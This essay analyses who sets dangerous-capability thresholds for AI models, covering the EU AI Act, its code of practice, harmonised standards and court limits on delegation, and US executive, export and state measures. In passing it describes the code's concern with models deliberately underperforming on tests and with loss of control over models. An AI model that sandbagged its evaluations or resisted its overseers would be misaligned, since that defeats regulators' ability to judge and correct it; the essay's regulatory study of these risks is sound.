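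Limited staffing gives the Commission a practical reason to care where the threshold lies. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers. With eighteen models above the threshold, that is two people per model, and with forty it would be fewer than one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A higher threshold would let a small team examine each model more closely, but the extra duties would apply to fewer models.

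### Would a new figure survive in court?

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate power to the Commission only over "non-essential elements". Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate. The Court of Justice can annul a delegated act that exceeds these limits.

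The leading case on what "essential" means is Parliament v Council (C-355/10, 2012). In 2010 the Council used a power to supplement the EU's border code to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU border agency. The rules let guards stop and search ships, seize them and take the people on board to another country. Parliament sued, and the Court annulled the rules but kept them in effect until the legislature replaced them.

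The Court held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices in which the legislature has to weigh conflicting interests. It added that some powers interfere so much with fundamental rights that the legislature must be involved. Judges decide whether a provision is essential on objective grounds, taking account of the field concerned, so the legislature can't settle the matter by calling it non-essential. The case arose under an older procedure, but the Court has since applied the same approach to delegated acts under Article 290.

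Someone who wanted to overturn a new compute figure could argue that choosing it means balancing the freedom to do business against public safety. A higher figure would free companies from safety duties, while a lower one would impose those duties on more of them, under threat of large fines. France and Germany argued for a higher figure on economic grounds, which suggests that governments also regard the choice as political.

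The Commission could reply that the legislators have already made the political choice. They decided what extra duties apply to the most advanced models, set the initial threshold and instructed the Commission to keep it in line with the state of the art. The threshold also creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut.

The Commission appears to have the stronger argument for a moderate change to the compute figure. It has to compare models to find out which ones match the most advanced, but it does not have to decide how many deaths or how much damage the public should accept. It would still have some political discretion, since "the most advanced" could mean the top three models or the top twenty. But the Frontex rules gave guards coercive powers over people, whereas a new figure would adjust a number that the legislature chose and expected to change.

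A delegated act that set a true danger threshold would be harder to defend legally. For example, the Commission might cover any model able to break into a defended network in more than half its attempts. To choose that score, it would have to weigh public safety against the harm of delay, with no guidance from the Act on how to do so. The Commission would therefore take less legal risk by updating the compute figure, which is a poor measure of danger, than by replacing it with a better measure.

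Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the thresholds to keep them in line with the state of the art. If the Commission raised the figure mainly to help European firms, a court could find that it had used the power for the wrong purpose, even if the figure is non-essential.

EU judges have been willing to examine technical tests closely. In 2013 the Commission adopted a delegated act on energy labels for vacuum cleaners, which relied on tests with an empty dust container. The manufacturer Dyson sued because cleaners use energy differently as they fill up. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the underlying law required labels to reflect energy consumption during use, and that the Commission could not disregard this essential element (C-44/16 P). The General Court annulled the delegated act the following year. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a benchmark whose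 conditions were too unlike real use, but it might have to wait a long time for a ruling, since the labels had been in shops for four years by the time Dyson won.

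## What does the EU code of practice leave to AI companies?

Under the EU AI Act, developers whose models exceed the compute threshold have extra duties. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but it doesn't specify when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards or to keep it off the market. A code of practice adds detail but leaves most decisions about capability thresholds to the companies.

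### The legal status of the code

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether a code covers the Act's duties and publish the result.

Signing the code is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties, though the code's objectives include a warning that adherence isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

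Article 56, as adopted in 2024, also lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a measure for applying a law uniformly, and give it "general validity" in the EU. It is unclear whether general validity would bind developers who never signed. A committee of national officials votes on implementing acts and can block them, but Parliament can't. The Commission endorsed the current code through a lighter procedure, an adequacy assessment, in which national governments had a say through the AI Board. Parliament had no say in that assessment, although it can veto a new compute threshold.

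### Who wrote it and who signed

In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, which concern all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance for models with systemic risk. Their chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, recommended in a 2024 paper with Koessler and Schuett that capability should determine when a model needs extra safety measures. The final code takes the same approach.

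Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies lobbied throughout, and participants had little time for each round. The chairs published a first draft in mid-November 2024, and the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) closed on 28 November. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not yet dealt with it. Comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* were due by 30 March 2025.

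The final version of the code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in Article 56. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed it on 1 August, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. If no adequate code had existed by 2 August, the Commission could have written common rules itself through an implementing act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers did not sign either. All of these companies still have to obey the Act if they offer models in the EU.

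### What signatories must do

In the safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
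- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy, the environment or democratic processes.

Each signatory writes a framework for managing these risks. For each of the four, the framework must define "systemic risk tiers", the code's term for capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though a company may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

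On a plain reading of the last rule, OpenAI now needs a higher cyber tier, because its own findings put Astra in the current top one. The rule keeps a company from running out of thresholds, but it doesn't prevent it from releasing a model that has passed all the old ones.

The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so reaching a tier doesn't by itself stop a release. The company must add a "safety margin" to allow for errors, including tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

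Companies already worked in much this way voluntarily, and the code now lets a regulator inspect what they do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the code's measures with companies' existing practices. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, compared five companies' frameworks with the code. Two of those frameworks, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were older than the code's final text.

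### Rules for testing

The code is much more specific about how to test. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities, which can include better software around the model, more computation and further training. They must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. These requirements would exclude some of the choices that can hide a capability, such as running the model in software that discards its reasoning.

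A company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who are financially and managerially independent of it. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the company searches early and still can't find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, the company must take the added uncertainty into account.

The second exception is the closest thing in the code to a capability threshold. A new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and there is no other reason to expect materially more risk. The reference model can be one that was on the market before July 2025, or a later one that went through the full assessment and whose risks the company found acceptable. The code thus treats the abilities of mid-2025 models as a tolerable baseline, unless there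 are reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

A company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model goes through the full assessment and then serves as the reference for the next one, small gains could add up to a large one without an outside evaluator testing any of the models. The AI Office would have to compare the latest model with a much older one to notice the change.

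Another relative threshold applies to security. The code does not require signatories to protect a model from theft if the weights of a more capable model are freely downloadable. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little. But it means that any developer, including one that has never signed the code, can release signatories from this commitment for their weaker models by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

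### What the code leaves open

The code sets no benchmark, passing score or number of attempts for any of the four risks. It requires tiers to be "measurable" but lets a company express its estimate of a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A company could argue that a tier is measurable if experts can judge whether a model has reached it. The AI Office could reply that outsiders can't check a tier without a score.

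Many of the open decisions depend on the word "appropriate", which applies to the tiers and the size of the safety margin. The code's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice or something more advanced. "Best practice" means what developers of models with systemic risk accept as best. These developers' own practices therefore help determine what the code requires of them, although several rules call for the state of the art, which must go beyond best practice.

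To protect a model from theft, the code requires companies to consider, at a minimum, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and a large existing attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. The code does not describe a minimum attacker for testing what a model could do if misused. Each company writes its own scenarios, and its tests must then match the abilities of the attackers in them.

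Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network once in every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $168, the median cost per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's tests. If the attempts are independent and the victim never notices, an attacker with $10,000 can afford 59 attempts and has about a 6% chance of success. An attacker with $1 million can afford around 5,950 and is almost certain to succeed. The same model could therefore look fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on which attacker the company had in mind. The code could have used its €1 million adversary for both purposes.

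The company also decides how much weight to give outside input. Its framework must explain "whether and, if so, by what process" input from governments and other external actors influences its decision to proceed. A company could say that it has no such process. It must report what its outside evaluators found, subject to confidentiality, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. As a result, people outside the AI Office might be unable to compare two companies' cyber tiers, even if the tiers are very different.

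### Cyber offence, from the Act to OpenAI

The legislators named cyberattacks as a concern but did not set a capability threshold. The AI Act's preamble lists "offensive cyber capabilities", including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, among the risks that international approaches have identified. The Commission then appointed the chairs who oversaw the drafting of the code of practice and, with the AI Board, judged the code adequate.

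The code narrows the concern to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model counts as a risk if it "significantly" lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they could do. Companies could still set very different thresholds under this definition. One could set its threshold at the point where a model helps a beginner do what a competent hacker already can, and another at the point where the model surpasses the best human teams.

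OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the capability thresholds for the company's models. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published two days before enforcement began, reports OpenAI's account of how its safety work fits the code. OpenAI chose how capable a model must be to reach the top cyber tier and also decided that Astra had reached it.

| Decision about cyber offence | Who made it |
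|---|---|
| Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | Parliament and Council |
| Every signatory must treat cyber offence as such a risk | The chairs, with the Commission's and AI Board's endorsement |
| Tiers must be measurable and based on capability | The chairs, with the same endorsement |
| How capable a model must be to reach the top tier | OpenAI |
| Which tests and results show that it has | OpenAI, within the code's rules on testing |
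| Whether Astra reached that tier | OpenAI |

Other signatories can make different choices. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by expected harm, so the threshold could be higher or lower than OpenAI's. Anthropic no longer has a cyber category in its own policy, but as a signatory it still needs cyber tiers, which would have to appear in any framework it sends to the AI Office.

### Can the AI Office reject a weak threshold?

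The arrangement is defensible because a developer knows its model better than anyone else and can see new abilities before release. It can also revise a tier in weeks, while a change to the Act would take years. The developer must also set its risk criteria in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies determine their own acceptable level of risk, but argues that setting the criteria early keeps them from relaxing their tolerance when they want to release a model.

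This protection is limited because a company may update its framework. It must record how and why it did so, keep the framework at least state of the art, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The regulator would therefore see a convenient last-minute change, but these rules wouldn't stop a company from raising a tier several months before a launch and giving a plausible explanation.

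The AI Office is the main safeguard. It receives each unredacted framework and a model report that must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report includes test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the Office thinks a tier is too lenient, it can use its enforcement powers. These powers include evaluating models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

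The timetable makes early intervention hard, however. A developer must finalise its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and send it to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it, so the Office might have only a week to read a new framework before the release. The model report is due by the day of release. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The code doesn't require the AI Office to approve anything before the release.

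The code also doesn't give the AI Office a figure to enforce. To reject a company's tier, officials would have to show that it was not "appropriate" or that the company had failed in its duty under the Act to reduce systemic risk. Their best evidence would probably be a comparison with other companies. If four companies required strong safeguards at one level of hacking ability and a fifth waited for a much higher one, the fifth would have trouble defending its choice. The AI Office is well placed to make this comparison because it sees every signatory's full framework. But the comparison wouldn't help if all the companies were equally lenient.

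The main objection to the code is that each company decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and the people who would bear that danger have no part in the decision. I think the objection is right about the tiers but less so about the tests, because the code takes away much of a company's freedom to make a model look weaker than it is.

So far, the public signs of enforcement have mostly concerned other parts of the code. In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the first formal requests covered protection against theft by humans or AI, outside evaluators' access, the handling of outside safety recommendations and the monitoring of models after release. She did not mention risk tiers. Mätzler reports that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead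 scientific adviser to support model testing.

In the autumn, attention turned to safety incidents at the companies, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated as a test of the new powers. By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These inquiries could lead officials to ask whether the companies had set their tiers correctly, but no public decision has yet found a tier too high.

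The July 2025 text of the code appears to be current. The AI Office can encourage a revision, and it chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the text. There is no public sign that the signatories have agreed on common tiers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company must oversee, manage and check systemic risk, and offers a detailed checklist. Companies have no comparable checklist for deciding how capable a model must be to reach a tier.

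## What can standards bodies decide, and within what limits?

The AI Act treats the code of practice as a stopgap until engineers write a harmonised standard. A standard could give developers the shared capability threshold that the code lacks, but none does yet. The EU's courts have also limited how much a body outside the Commission may decide.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

The European Commission starts the process with a request that lists the legal requirements a standard should cover. For AI, it sends these requests to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, which set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021. Experts join JTC 21 through their country's standards body. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that several EU officials attend its meetings as "European Counsellors". They check that the text fits the Act but don't draft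 any of it.

Once JTC 21 has a draft, the national bodies comment on it and vote. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the Commission assesses whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard falls short of the law, but the Commission decides how to respond. Parliament therefore has less control over a standard than over a delegated act, which it can veto.

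Citation creates a presumption of conformity. Authorities must treat a company that follows the standard as complying with the duties it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show compliance another way.

Under Article 40 of the Act, a harmonised standard couldn't decide which general-purpose models have systemic risk. The article's current text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, applies the presumption of conformity to the duties in Sections 2 and 3 of the chapter on these models, while the rules on which models have systemic risk are in Section 1. A standard could specify how capable a model must be before its developer needs stronger safeguards, a decision the code leaves to each company.

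### When the Commission can write the rules itself

The Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies fail to produce suitable standards. The European Commission's *Article 41* lists the main grounds, which include standards that are late, neglect fundamental rights or depart from the request. The Commission can act only if it also does not expect to be able to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution".

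Common specifications are closer to binding than standards are. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity, but one that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.41*. Common specifications are implementing acts, so Parliament can't block them.

Under Article 41, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has already requested a standard on the subject. By October 2026 it had not requested one for general-purpose models, so it could not use this power to set a score as the threshold for dangerous capability, even if it thought the companies' own tiers were too lenient. It would first have to request a standard, then wait for a refusal, a missed deadline or an inadequate standard.

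The Commission has also been reluctant to use the power where it had better grounds. The standards for high-risk systems (AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or as a safety component in a regulated product) were late, but officials told EU lawmakers they weren't considering common specifications at that point, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*.

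### The state of the work in late 2026

In May 2023, the Commission made its first request for AI standards, covering high-risk systems in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the second national vote when the first was favourable.

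The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it (Digital Policy Alert). The others were still in preparation that month. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to assign responsibility, keep records and correct mistakes. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as mainly for companies that supply high-risk systems. It doesn't limit an AI system's capabilities.

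JTC 21 had no power to postpone the law, but its delays contributed to the legislators' decision to do so. The Digital Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the main duties for high-risk systems would have begun. It postponed those duties to December 2027 for sensitive uses and to August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council gave the late standards as one of their reasons.

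The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. Such approval might have given the code "general validity" in the EU. The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The main remaining ways to impose one capability threshold on every developer are a new law, a delegated act or, if a request to standards bodies fails, a common specification.

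MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the code of practice before launching standards for general-purpose models. Article 40 requires the Commission to make its requests "without undue delay", but adds "as applicable" for these models, which gives the Commission some room to wait. As a result, no harmonised standard sets a capability threshold for general-purpose models or specifies a test for one.

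A request wouldn't produce a threshold quickly. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation, and at that pace a standard the Commission requested in January 2027 would take effect in June 2030. The Commission proposed reforms in October 2026 to speed up standard-setting, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). But hacking tests can go out of date within months, so a standard that named a particular test could be obsolete long before it was cited.

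The worldwide standards bodies ISO and IEC have published more on AI, through a joint committee called SC 42. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The Commission asked for EN 18286 because it judged that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 didn't match the Act. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks but leaves each organisation to decide which risks it will accept. ISO/IEC TS 4213 explains how to measure the performance of models that sort things into categories, but it doesn't set a pass mark. ISO/IEC 42119, a newer series on testing, includes a project on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. None of these sets a threshold for dangerous capability. If ISO and IEC agreed on one, CEN could adopt their text in full as a European standard.

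### What engineers can settle

A good standard would fix many of the problems with capability tests. It could require testers to report the number of attempts, the harness, the budget and the model's starting access, and to use tasks that weren't in the training data. Engineers could also check the standard by having several laboratories test the same model. If, hypothetically, one laboratory got 38% and another got 62%, the method would be too imprecise to support a threshold of 50%.

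Whether 50% is the right threshold is a different kind of question, and EU toy law has handled such questions in two ways. The 2009 Toy Safety Directive limits how much lead may leach out of a toy, and a harmonised standard describes how to measure it. For noise, the directive requires only that toys don't damage children's hearing, and a standard sets the decibel limits.

So standards bodies do sometimes decide how much of a hazard is acceptable. Scientists have studied hearing loss for decades and have a good idea of how it increases with volume, but they have no comparable evidence on how much more harm to expect when a model's success rate at hacking rises from 20% to 40%.

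A standard can also define levels without deciding who must meet which. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical electronics, defines four "safety integrity levels". For equipment in continuous use, the strictest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and the loosest allows less than one per 100,000 hours. The level a factory needs depends on how much risk is tolerable there, which the standard leaves others to decide. An AI standard could define levels of hacking ability in the same way, perhaps by how much an attacker would have to spend to succeed. The legislature could then decide which duties start at which level.

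Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, doubts that technical measurements can ever define safety. He argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that use the software. If he is right, even a perfect test of a model would miss some of what makes it dangerous, such as whether companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, worry that industry's part in writing standards could weaken the rules.

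### May a private body choose the score?

Suppose a harmonised standard required strong safeguards for any model that breaks into a defended test network in more than 20% of its attempts. A developer whose model scored 15% could use weaker safeguards and still follow the standard. It would then be presumed to have met its duty to reduce the risk unless the AI Office proved otherwise. The committee that chose 20% would in practice have set the threshold for every developer that followed the standard.

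The oldest legal obstacle is Meroni v High Authority (9/56, 1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it strictly supervises their use, but not wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace the authority's.

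Choosing 20% would probably involve wide discretion, because the right score depends on how the threshold setter weighs a missed model against a needless delay, and Article 55 gives no guidance on that. The Commission could reduce this discretion by making that judgement in its request and specifying which attacker to assume. JTC 21 would then mostly have to work out which tasks and score fit those instructions.

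It isn't certain that Meroni applies to standards. The bodies in Meroni could make companies pay, whereas harmonised standards are voluntary and the Commission decides whether to cite them, so on one view the Commission hasn't delegated anything. Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advised the Court of Justice in a later case on standards, disagreed and described the system as a "controlled" delegation of legislative power to a private body.

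Some scholars of AI law have been more critical. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected standards bodies to do the real rule-making. Martin Ebers argued in *Standardizing AI* (2021) that AI standards require ethical and legal decisions that legislators can't outsource to private organisations.

The argument that the Commission keeps control is weakest when a standard sets a threshold score, such as 20%. Officials can check whether the standard covers everything in their request, but they can't check whether 20% is the right score unless the request specifies how much risk is acceptable. If they make that judgement themselves when they cite the standard, they are making a political choice that Parliament can't veto.

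The Court has allowed the EU's own agencies more discretion. In 2012 the EU gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to ban short selling, a way to profit from falling prices. The UK sued, partly on the basis of Meroni, and lost (C-270/12, 2014). ESMA could act only if financial markets or stability were threatened and national authorities hadn't dealt with the threat adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and any ban lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it. The Court found these powers precise enough and noted that judges could review how ESMA used them.

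*Mellowing Meroni* (Pelkmans and Simoncini, 2014) reads the judgment as relaxing the old doctrine for EU agencies. The judgment does less to relax the limits on CEN and CENELEC, private associations that the EU didn't create. But it suggests how the EU could lawfully give the 20% decision to an expert public agency. The legislature would have to write down the conditions and criteria, require the agency to consult others and keep its decisions open to review. An expiry date like the one on ESMA's measures would suit capability thresholds, because the tests go out of date quickly.

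### Could a court review the score?

In James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt (C-613/14, 2016), a builder sued its supplier, blaming the stone under the floors of a Dublin youth centre for cracks in the building. Their contract relied on the Irish version of a harmonised standard. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. A private body writes the text, but the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work.

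Judges could therefore settle what the 20% standard meant. If a developer argued that a network with no security team, such as AISI's Zero Energy, wasn't "defended", a national court could ask the Court of Justice for a binding interpretation, and JTC 21's opinion wouldn't be final.

It is less clear whether the Court could strike down the 20% itself. The EU treaties let it annul acts of EU institutions and agencies, and CEN is neither. The General Court indicated in 2017 that a company could challenge the Commission's decision to cite a standard (T-474/15), but the company would have to show that the decision directly affected it. Van Gestel and Micklitz (2013), in *European integration through standardization*, had argued that courts were starting to open private standards bodies to review. On a narrower reading of James Elliott, judges can interpret a standard but not annul it. Even on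 the broader reading, a judge could more easily tell that a standard departed from the Commission's request than that 20% was too high.

A private test method can greatly change the effect of a public limit, as a case about cigarettes shows. EU law caps tar at 10 milligrams per cigarette and requires ISO methods to measure it. The test machines leave the filter's tiny ventilation holes open, but smokers partly cover them with their lips and fingers, so they can inhale far more tar than the machines record. Dutch campaigners went to court, and in 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the law but ruled that the ISO methods couldn't bind the public, because the EU had never published them in the Official Journal (C-160/20). The methods could still bind companies that had access to them.

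The legislature set the tar limit itself, but the test made that limit laxer than it looked. A 20% hacking threshold would also be laxer than it looked if the standard prescribed a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every step.

### Could the test stay secret?

Standards bodies usually charge for their documents. iTeh Standards, for example, sells EN 18286 as a download (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal (C-588/21 P). The Court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so there is an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

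Anyone could therefore ask to read the 20% standard, which would help outsiders contest the threshold. But the test tasks may need to stay secret. If the standard contained them, the Commission could refuse to release the dangerous ones on grounds of public security. A public interest in disclosure can override the exception for commercial interests, but not the one for public security.

Secret rules are hard to enforce. In Heinrich (C-345/06, 2009), a passenger had to leave a plane in Vienna because he was carrying tennis rackets. The EU had kept its list of banned items secret for security reasons, and the Court of Justice held that an unpublished list couldn't impose obligations on individuals. A developer might make the same argument against a secret test.

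A standards body could try to avoid this by publishing the rule, the method and the passing score, and hiding only the individual tasks, as exam boards do. It is unclear whether a court would accept this. A 20% threshold is much stricter on easy tasks than on hard ones, so a developer that can't see the tasks doesn't fully know the rule.

Lawyers also disagree about what the 2024 judgment requires. It may only entitle people to copies on request, because it annulled a refusal to provide them, but its reasoning could support free publication of every harmonised standard. The court didn't decide whether standards bodies keep their copyright.

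The judgment also concerned finished standards, and their drafting remains harder to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting more open. For a capability threshold, the drafts and minutes could matter as much as the final text, because they would show who proposed 20% and which other figures the committee rejected.

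## Who sets the threshold in the United States, now and under the bills in Congress?

No federal statute in the United States sets a capability threshold for AI models or names anyone to set one. In early December 2026, several parties were making the decision anyway. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had authority under a presidential order, developers chose their own thresholds under state law, and the Commerce Department had used its export powers to restrict one model. Members of Congress had proposed several bills to replace or add to this arrangement, and the bills differ most in how much they leave to the companies.

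### The NSA's classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials until 1 August to set up its classified hacking tests. According to the text in the Federal Register, the NSA's director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, before deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that is very good at helping someone make a biological weapon could still fall below it.

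A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the threshold identifies models that are useful to defenders as well as dangerous.

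The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. It also gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court, so a company that thought the threshold was too low could not appeal under it. The president could also quickly change who sets the threshold by signing another order.

Outsiders cannot easily find out what happened after the August deadline. Officials must share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and the order does not require them to publish the threshold.

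By December the administration had gone beyond the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The order does not mention auditors, and Congress has not passed a law requiring them. The article also says that a bill requiring government approval before each release would be "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. If that is right, someone in the executive branch is deciding which models are safe enough to release, and no statute specifies who should decide or what standard they should apply.

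### Export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to the model.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, lists this among several unprecedented steps the administration took after April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, and that they contradict the order's disclaimer.

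The contradiction is more political than legal. The disclaimer covers only what officials may do under one section of the order. The power to control exports comes from a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A licence requirement can therefore disrupt an AI company's work at home, since many of its engineers may be foreign nationals.

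Congress did not write the 2018 act with dangerous AI models in mind, and the act sets no capability threshold for them. Anthropic therefore had no statutory score to check Fable 5 against before releasing it, and other developers could not tell from the statute whether their models would be next. The act also exempts export decisions from notice-and-comment rulemaking and from the usual form of judicial review.

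The strongest argument for this approach is its speed. The department acted within three days of the release, faster than any agency could have written a threshold by ordinary rulemaking. A statute could allow the same speed and still require officials to give their reasons afterwards, as some of the bills in Congress would.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The legislature wrote the compute and revenue figures into the statute and gave no agency the power to change them. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but a recommendation takes effect only if the legislature passes a new law.

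Under SB 53, the department should also consider whether a definition lets developers know before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it, and should favour definitions that meet these criteria. Both criteria count against a capability threshold, because nobody can be sure of a model's test scores before training it. The department would have to depart from them to some extent to recommend replacing 10²⁶ operations with a test.

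The statute leaves each developer to set the capability threshold in its own framework. A developer could choose a hacking test with a passing score of 20%, or a different test with a passing score of 80%.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. It also gives a state regulator some power to make rules, which California's law largely does not. The regulator could probably use this power to require more detail in the frameworks. It would have more trouble defending a rule that set one passing score for every company, because the act relies on each company to write its own framework.

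Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. It does not expressly authorise an agency to make rules, so it is unclear whether anyone in the state government could tell auditors which tests to use. If an auditor only compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework, a company that set its threshold at 80% and kept to it would pass, whether or not 80% was sensible.

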